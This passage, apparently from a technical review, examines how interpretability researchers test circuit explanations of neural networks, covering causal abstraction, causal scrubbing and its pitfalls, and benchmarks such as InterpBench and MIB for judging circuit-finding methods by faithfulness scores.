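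There is less evidence from larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and 266 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. Nobody can list all the circuits in a model that large, so researchers compare the circuits that different analysis choices produce.

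### A flexible map can fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
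- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third conditions. Because each input has its own activation, the map can assign to that activation whatever value the algorithm's variable takes on that input, like a lookup table. Because each output has at least one activation that produces it, the map can also convert every swapped state into an activation that produces the algorithm's output for that state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

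Their experiments showed that researchers can often learn such a map anyway. The map was a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, this map reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. The flexible map fitted this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. It also fitted trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, the flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although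 the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

A high IIA can therefore reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network computes. On the object-comparison task, however, even the flexible maps did not fit an algorithm that stores the whole first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, which is chance level, with every kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small.

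### Would a simpler map be enough?

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup-table construction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have such representations, and a linear map could miss them.

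Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no connection to later layers, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

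Suppose the map uses the diagonal between these two directions as its variable. A sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman differ by 2 along the gender neuron and by 0 along the verb direction. Swapping the diagonal coordinate moves the activation by 1 along both. If moving by 1 along the verb direction is enough to change the verb from singular to plural, the test appears to show that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

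Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. Their experiments used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map produced the false link between gender and verb number, which also held for sentences not used to learn the map.

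The same method gave a more plausible explanation of how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. The proposed variable records whether the model has to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The learned map performed well on held-out sums. But deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so the deletion does not prove that the model ignores those dimensions. A stronger reason for doubt is that the same carry signal could also be linked to changes in the answer other than 10, even though those changes have nothing to do with carrying.

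Restricting the map further helped in this case, since earlier work that used only rotations had failed to find the carry variable. But rotations do not remove the problem completely, and DAS can also succeed through pathways that the model does not normally use.

### Testing on new inputs and accounting for the rest of the network

Testing on held-out inputs helps if they differ from the training inputs in the right way. The flexible maps fitted to Pythia scored well on new sentences that used names from the training inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, the scores were low, which suggests that the maps had learned facts about particular names. The carry-one map passed because its test sums were of the same kind as its training sums.

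Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. IIA does not require this, because it only tests the activations that the map links to a variable. Under the stricter requirement, the carry-one explanation would have to include whatever lets Llama keep adding correctly after the two dimensions are gone. Researchers would then need to explain much more of the network, and Méloux and colleagues note that the computational difficulty of such questions may rule out a unique answer.

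Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for predicting or controlling the network. Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation's success on one set of prompts supports using it more widely only if that success rules out explanations that would work on those prompts but fail on others. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

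### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues separate three levels of causal claim, and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Activations at this layer predict refusal | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | Whether other pathways could have the same effect, and whether the result holds for new prompts |
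| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model's refusals, a particular change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed can check some counterfactuals, but the result may depend on whether later components recompute their values or keep the original ones.

At each level, the evidence may narrow the options only to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. Researchers who claim to have found "the" circuit therefore need separate evidence that no other circuit would do as well. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. Some of these may not be overstatements, because researchers often use words such as "encodes" loosely.

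### When it matters that several explanations pass

Some competing explanations are two wordings of the same mechanism. Two of the formulas that passed for one of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks were:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

These explanations are logically equivalent, and the search matched them to the same neurons with "on" and "off" reversed. Counting them separately exaggerates the lack of uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues give a comparable example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

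Other explanations agree on every tested input but disagree on new ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study the task of deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. One kind of algorithm sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, n. Another only checks for duplicates, which is enough as long as no other numbers can appear. For n = 3, both accept 3, 1, 2 and reject 1, 2, 2. If the list could also contain 4, the sorting algorithm would reject 1, 2, 4, but the duplicate check would accept it. To predict how the network will behave on new inputs, a researcher has to find out which algorithm it uses.

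Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two published analyses of the same model on the same algorithmic task that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. They recommend giving particular weight to how well an explanation predicts data its authors did not have when they devised it.

Sun and Toneva propose treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two networks, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means this comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

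They tested this on 600 transformers built to implement six known algorithms for the list task, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged only 0.01. For trained language models, the method requires a circuit to be identified first, so an error about which components matter would also affect the variants and the score.

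## Causal scrubbing tested on small programs with known workings

A causal test should reject false explanations. Researchers can rarely check whether it does so in a trained network, because nobody knows for certain which explanation is true. They can check on a small program they wrote themselves, by testing true and false explanations of it and seeing which pass. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues did this for causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

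### How a hypothesis determines the swaps

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis is a diagram of a computation, with a map from each step to a part of the network. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at each step. For example, if a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should not hurt performance. Causal scrubbing makes random swaps like this throughout the network and measures whether performance drops.

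Redwood Research gives the example of a network that receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the same for the second number, and D is true if either check succeeds. The third number does not matter, and neither does component C, which also feeds into D. One round of the test could go as follows:

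1. Draw a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label. Under the hypothesis, D is true for this input.
2. Draw another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. Draw an input for A that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on A's check. Since 8 is greater than 3, (4, 1, 9) would do. Draw one for B in the same way. Since 0 is not greater than 3, (2, 3, 6) would do. For C, draw any input at all.
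4. Compute A with 4 as the first number and B with 3 as the second. Fill in the numbers that should not matter to A or B from other random inputs.
5. Pass the activations of A, B and C to D, and compare the network's prediction with the label from step 1.

The scrubbed loss is the average error over many rounds, and it should equal the network's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is right. The procedure is recursive, since the input drawn for each component limits the choices for the components that feed into it. Redwood Research's test of its most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance used runs that combined parts of up to 51 inputs.

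The interchange interventions in the previous section change a variable's value and check that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, while causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is correct. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev compared these two approaches with a third in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023), and showed that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

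### The share of loss recovered

Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (model loss − random loss) × 100%

The random loss is the model's loss after the researchers shuffle the labels, which removes any connection between questions and answers. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not change the average loss. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%.

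For the parentheses checker, a hypothesis about what three attention heads compute recovered 93% of the loss. Adding claims about how the heads compute it reduced the score to 72%. More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they permit more swaps, and each swap can expose an error.

### Twenty-four hypotheses about one sum

Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that adds four digits from left to right, as ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits, using 10,000 resamples and squared error as the loss.

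The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the order that only swaps the first two digits, since x1 + x0 is the same sum. The other orders had higher losses, which rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

A wrong order raises the loss because it allows swaps that change the total. Suppose the program's first step adds the first two digits, but the hypothesis says it adds the last two. Scrubbing may then replace the first step's result on 4, 9, 6, 1 with its result on 2, 3, 5, 2, because the last two digits add up to 7 in both inputs. This changes the first step's result from 13 to 5.

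The same task shows why the percentage is hard to interpret. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* points out that the random loss is higher than the loss from a sensible guess made without any information. In this task, a program that ignored its input and always answered 18, the average total, would have a squared error of 33 and so "recover" 52% of the loss.

### Errors that cancel in the average

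In two other experiments, a false hypothesis passed. The first task was XOR, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The program returned the first bit, but the hypothesis was that it returned the second.

Under this hypothesis, any two inputs with the same second bit are interchangeable. After a swap, the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the program's answer:

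| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Program's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the program worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so the average error stays at 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues measured 0.51, a difference they attribute to sampling noise. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered, although the formula is undefined here because the program does no better than shuffled labels, which makes the denominator zero.

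Their second example avoids this problem. The program adds a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many. The last number is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

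The four cases are equally common, so the average error is (2 + 0 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 2, the same as without scrubbing. Shuffled labels gave an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (2 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 100%.

This cancellation depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the program's loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss would be (4 + 0 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 6, which would expose the false hypothesis. Cancellation also requires a model that makes mistakes, because if a model is right on every input, scrubbing cannot improve some answers to offset the ones it makes worse. Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend caution with models that do a task poorly. They make no claim about how often cancellation happens in trained networks.

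### A false hypothesis that outscores the model

Scrubbing can even make a model appear better than it is. In an example from Redwood Research's appendix, a model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. Half the questions are in easy mode and half in hard mode:

| Mode | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
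| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model does best by guessing in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and saying "I don't know" in hard mode, for 0 points. Its overall average is then 0.25.

Under the false hypothesis that the model guesses in easy mode but gives the right answer in hard mode, scrubbing can replace a hard question whose answer is 1 with any input on which the hypothesis gives 1. Half of these inputs are hard questions, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy questions on which it guesses 1, which is the right answer to the original question. Hard questions now earn 5 points on average. Easy questions fall to 0.25, because half of the guesses become "I don't know". The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

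A researcher who checks for any change in the score would notice this one. An artificial gain is more dangerous when it offsets a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests that this could happen with the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the score of the right name. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing can disrupt them, which raises performance and can hide that the hypothesis also omits a useful component.

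### Different calculations with the same result

Another program tested whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, but the hypothesis was that it tested whether x0 is greater than x1. The two tests always agree for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the scrubbed loss was 0.

Scheurer and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of the method. The hypothesis represents the whole comparison as one step, so it specifies only that step's result. Similarly, the claim that part of a network sorts a list does not specify which sorting algorithm it uses. Scrubbing could detect the difference if the hypothesis divided one algorithm into several steps and the network used another algorithm.

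The two comparisons are equivalent only on the test inputs. With x0 = −1 and x1 = 2, the first is true and the second is false. Redwood Research notes a similar problem when two features always occur together in the dataset. Both features make the same inputs interchangeable, so scrubbing cannot show which one a component detects.

### A strong prediction instead of a verdict

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, commented on these results in the discussion below *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. Shlegeris argued that the method computes a particularly strong prediction of a hypothesis, which is that all the permitted swaps together will leave the average unchanged. A failed prediction is evidence against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be wrong if the prediction succeeds, because "False hypotheses can make true predictions". Shlegeris regretted that the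 original write-up presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

Shlegeris also rejected the complaint that scrubbing sets too high a standard, but was unsure how bad a middling score is. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood Research to stop working in the area a few months later. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

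### Scoring each input or the worst swap

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. A commenter proposed doing this by averaging the size of each input's change in loss, instead of comparing the two average losses, so that increases and decreases don't cancel.

Another proposal was to look for the permitted swap that does the most damage. A completely correct hypothesis would still pass, because none of its swaps would change the result. Applied to the two false hypotheses above, the proposals give:

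| Measure | First-bit program | Sum with an offset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average loss after scrubbing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average size of the change in loss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average loss with the worst swap for each input | 1 | 3 |

Each measure exposes both errors, but according to one reply, the worst-case score gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Redwood Research's appendix describes a different adversarial test, in which an opponent adds details to the hypothesis to change the score as much as possible. Both the original hypothesis and the addition must then permit each swap. In the hash example, the opponent could add that the mode matters. The test could then swap hard questions only for other hard questions, and the score would return to 0.25.

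The opponent could also expose the false hypothesis about the XOR program by forbidding swaps between 01 and 11 while allowing them between 00 and 10. The average errors on the four inputs would then be 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which would raise the loss from 0.5 to 0.75.

The sum with an offset would still pass. After a swap, the program's error is 2 plus the replacement number minus the original one. Within any group of interchangeable inputs, the replacements and the originals have the same average, so the loss stays at 2 however the opponent divides the inputs. The general method also has an unsolved problem. The opponent may want to describe the network with a diagram of a different shape, and Redwood Research did not know how to combine two diagrams with different shapes. It suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

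### Average loss or the model's outputs

Several commenters objected to comparing average losses at all. They suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, for instance using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One described a model that closely follows sin(x), tested on data where the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed model that followed cos(x) instead would have the same average squared error over a full cycle, despite giving very different answers.

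Redwood Research preferred average loss because some of a model's behaviour is noise. A hypothesis that reproduced every output of a network with random weights would have to account for all its meaningless variation. That variation may be irrelevant if the aim is to explain why a model does well on average. A critic replied that a leftover memorised circuit could look like harmless noise on one dataset and cause failures on another.

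The choice depends on what the explanation claims. If it claims to show how a model arrives at its answers, comparing outputs is the stricter test and would expose both cases of cancellation above. But matching outputs does not establish the internal mechanism, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier version of the Redwood Research write-up. A reply below the appendix gives the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis with a single sin(x) component would match its outputs exactly but miss the two components that cancel.

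### Worst-case scores for published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied worst-case scoring to three published circuits in trained transformers. One was the IOI circuit. The second completes the description of a Python function with the name of its next parameter, and the third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. For each circuit, they paired 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination. They resample-ablated the connections outside the circuit and computed the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit:

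| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases can suggest what a circuit leaves out. For IOI, they often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so this explanation needs further testing. The year circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

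The random pairing makes this a demanding test because paired IOI prompts could differ in object and place, not only in names as in the original dataset. Some of the divergence may therefore be unrelated to the choice between the two names.

Random sampling cannot guarantee finding the worst case, but it can give an upper bound on how common bad cases are. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 independent samples has at least a 95% chance of being no lower than the true 99th percentile.

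## Whether faithfulness scores pick the better circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, but researchers now often run an algorithm that proposes candidate circuits, then keep the one with the best faithfulness score. This makes sense only if better circuits tend to get better scores. To check this, researchers need another way to tell which circuit is better. They have tried both training networks to contain a known circuit and comparing circuits on a second measure of behaviour.

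### Training a network to contain a known circuit

A published circuit may be wrong, so it is an uncertain standard for testing faithfulness scores. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped the activations of single components in GPT-2 small and found that some components outside the IOI circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Networks compiled directly from a program have a known circuit, but most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers, 85 to follow the steps of a compiled program and one to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Each step of the algorithm is assigned to a specific part of the network, such as one attention head.

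Training penalises three kinds of error:

1. The network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. An interchange intervention on a step of the algorithm and on its assigned component leads to different outputs.
3. Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit changes the answer.

An earlier method used only the first two penalties, which can miss effects from components outside the assigned one. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2 with one component, but two other components add x and subtract x. Their contributions cancel, so every swap of the assigned component gives the predicted result. Swapping only one of the other two would change the answer, and the third penalty discourages such changes.

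Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until each passed both intervention tests on all the validation data. After training, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Mean ablation gave similar results, but zero ablation did not. In one model, at least half the components outside the circuit changed 75% or more of the outputs when set to zero. This can happen because the third penalty allows a component to contribute the same amount on every input, and zero ablation removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

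### Four ways to find a circuit automatically

The studies below use four main search methods:

- **ACDC** (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the output barely changes.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of patching each edge, by multiplying the change in the edge's signal by the gradient, which is how steeply the output score rises or falls with that signal.
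- **EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values.
- **Edge subnetwork probing (Edge-SP)** learns which edges to keep, with a penalty for each one, while trying to preserve the model's output.

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it considers, whereas EAP scores all the edges with one forward and one backward pass, according to *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). EAP's estimate can be wrong when the output is not linear in the signal. Suppose the score equals the signal x up to a maximum of 1, and patching lowers x from 2 to 0. The score falls from 1 to 0, but EAP estimates no effect because the score is flat around x = 2. An exact version of EAP-IG uses the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, and gives the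 correct size, 0.5 × 2 = 1.

On the InterpBench models, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the built-in edges best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that these models have very small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, so EAP's poor performance may not carry over to ordinary networks.

### Faithfulness and overlap in one benchmark

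The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes both kinds of score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit-finding methods on IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as:

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit has every component ablated. f depends on how many edges a circuit keeps, so they measured it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarised the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between f and 1, and lower is better.

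CPR and CMD can disagree. A circuit that omits components like the Negative Name Movers can beat the full model, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. On IOI in Google's Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD also penalizes methods that correctly find strong negative components, because they include those components in small circuits, which lowers f.

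Nobody knows the true circuits in these language models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small IOI model with a built-in circuit, in the style of InterpBench. There they measured overlap by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Some of the results on IOI were:

| Method | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC in the built-in model (higher is better) |
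|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, using activations from another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, using mean activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

CMD and AUROC rank the methods differently. Exact patching had the best CMD but a lower AUROC than random scores. Across the ten entries with both scores, the rank correlation is about zero, and it rises to only about 0.35 without exact patching. This comparison is weak evidence about any one method because the CMD and AUROC scores come from different models, and the AUROC scores come from a single small one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples and testing each edge separately hurt exact patching.

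The two versions of EAP show how a method can score better on faithfulness without finding more of the circuit. The version that used activations from another input had a far better CMD than the version that used mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the benchmark's faithfulness test also replaces activations with those from another input, so the search resembles the evaluation. But in the model with a built-in circuit, using activations from another input recovered the circuit slightly less well than using mean activations.

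Later work on the benchmark has relied on faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared new methods from three teams. Some of these methods improved on the earlier CPR and CMD scores, but the published results include no AUROC for any of them.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the scores separately from the methods that search for circuits. It used fourteen tasks. Four used pretrained language models with published circuits: IOI, the later-year task (Greater-Than), the function-parameter task (Docstring), and acronym completion. The other ten used InterpBench models.

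Each candidate circuit was the task's published or built-in circuit with some components replaced by the same number from outside it. The replacements ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, and there were usually 180 candidates per task. All candidates for a task were the same size, because a larger circuit might do better just by keeping more of the model.

They measured each circuit in two ways:

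- **Faithfulness, F**, is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, averaged over 100 validation prompts. The signals outside the circuit come from resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
- **Held-out behaviour, Q**, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, over 100 separate test prompts. It always uses resampling. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that give a later year.

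A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher Q has lower F:

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Here B is the better circuit by the test measure and W the worse one. Keeping the test prompts separate prevents a circuit from looking better merely because it suits the prompts used to score its faithfulness. The rates below are shares of all pairs of edited circuits, including ties:

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
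|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On Greater-Than, choosing the circuit with the higher score under zero ablation would be slightly worse than tossing a coin. Wrong choices lost an average of 25.5 percentage points of Q.

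Under resampling, most losses were small, with a median of one percentage point on the four pretrained-model tasks. For IOI, Q is calculated from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacement inputs each), so one point is three answers. Some of these reversals could easily be sampling noise. Across the four tasks combined, only 0.7% of all pairs were both misranked and at least five points apart under resampling, compared with 21% under zero ablation.

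Geng and colleagues then ran each of the four search methods 30 times per task, on a further set of prompts, and compared circuits found by the same method. Under resampling, the results were:

| Method | Misranked pairs, pretrained models | Average loss in Q when misranked | Misranked pairs, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% |
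| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% |

Reversal rates are higher for the pretrained models than for the edited circuits, but the choice between circuits matters less. Repeated runs of one method tend to find circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. Only 36 of the 959 reversals in the pretrained models led to a loss of five points or more.

Changing the formula for faithfulness made little difference. Under resampling, scores based on KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs from pretrained models, compared with 17.6% for differences in probability and 16.4% for logit difference.

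### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these reversals to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive some of the replaced signals, so their inputs differ from those in the intact model. One circuit may score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it is no closer to what the model normally does.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In each, the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points of Q, and the faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit on both the validation and test prompts. Half the cases came from resampling and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. For each pair, they:

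1. Recorded the signals in the intact model on each prompt.
2. Chose a random subset of the connections outside the circuits and gave them their intact signals, leaving the other replacements in place.
3. Checked on the validation prompts whether the better circuit now had the higher faithfulness score.
4. If it did, restored the same connections on the test prompts and checked again.

The experiment used ten subsets at each of five sizes, from 80% of the available groups of connections down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one subset corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, a 5% subset was enough, typically one group of about 17 connections.

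This is good evidence that the rankings depend on the surrounding signals, since the circuits did not change, but weaker evidence that intact signals help the score rank better circuits higher. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and one success was enough. If a random restoration had an even chance of reversing any ranking, ten attempts would almost always include a reversal. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would mainly show that close rankings are easy to reverse.

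Restoration also cannot replace the usual score. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may carry information the circuit could not compute by itself. If every signal outside the circuit were restored, any circuit would match the model perfectly.

### What makes a circuit "better"

The conclusion depends on whether Q identifies the better circuit. Q uses different prompts than faithfulness does, and it counts answers instead of comparing probabilities. These differences can cause a reversal without any difference in context.

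For example, suppose a model always gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. Circuit A gives "Mary" 0.55 on every prompt. Circuit B matches the model exactly on nine prompts out of ten, but gives "Mary" 0.49 on the tenth:

| Circuit | Agreement with the model's answers | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.29 |
| B | 90% | 0.04 |

Faithfulness scores B higher, so by the study's definition it misranks this pair by ten points. But B reproduces the model's probabilities far better, and A always gets the answer right by a narrow margin. Neither measure shows which circuit contains more of the model's mechanism. The resampling results use the same type of intervention for F and Q, so they can be read as a baseline for how often two reasonable scores disagree on different prompts.

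The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than is harder to dismiss. The circuits, prompts and values of Q were the same in both cases, so the change of ablation must have caused the rise. But Q itself uses resampling, so it is likely to agree more with faithfulness under resampling than under zero ablation. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. Context distortion also affects Q, because the circuit still receives activations from other prompts.

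Geng and colleagues defend Q by noting that the ten built-in circuits agree with their models on 97% to 100% of test answers, and that replacing more of a circuit generally lowers Q. This supports Q as a measure of damage to a known circuit. However, the InterpBench models were trained so that swapping activations outside the circuit would not change the answer, which partly explains a high score under resampling. The published Docstring circuit, by comparison, has a Q of only 34%.

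Q does not single out the built-in circuit either. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit, and on the tenth both had 100%. The EAP-IG circuits may still contain the important parts of the mechanism. To make the built-in circuits work in their edge-based test, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each component, which increased the number of edges in one model's circuit from 30 to 587. A search method could drop some unimportant edges and add useful ones.

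The strongest evidence about mechanism comes from comparing built-in circuits with edited versions of them. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness under zero ablation misranked the circuits in 72% of these comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. The built-in circuit had a Q of 99.9%, so the score mostly ranked badly damaged circuits above one whose role was known from training. Zero ablation may fail here because it removes the constant contributions that InterpBench training allows. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked only 50 of 1,769 comparisons with built-in circuits, each by less than five points.

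Geng and colleagues accept that they have shown a "ranking failure relative to behavior, not mechanism identity". Their results justify distrusting both rankings based on zero ablation alone and small differences in faithfulness under any ablation. The results do not show how often researchers who use resampling end up with the wrong mechanism.

### How far built-in circuits resemble learned ones

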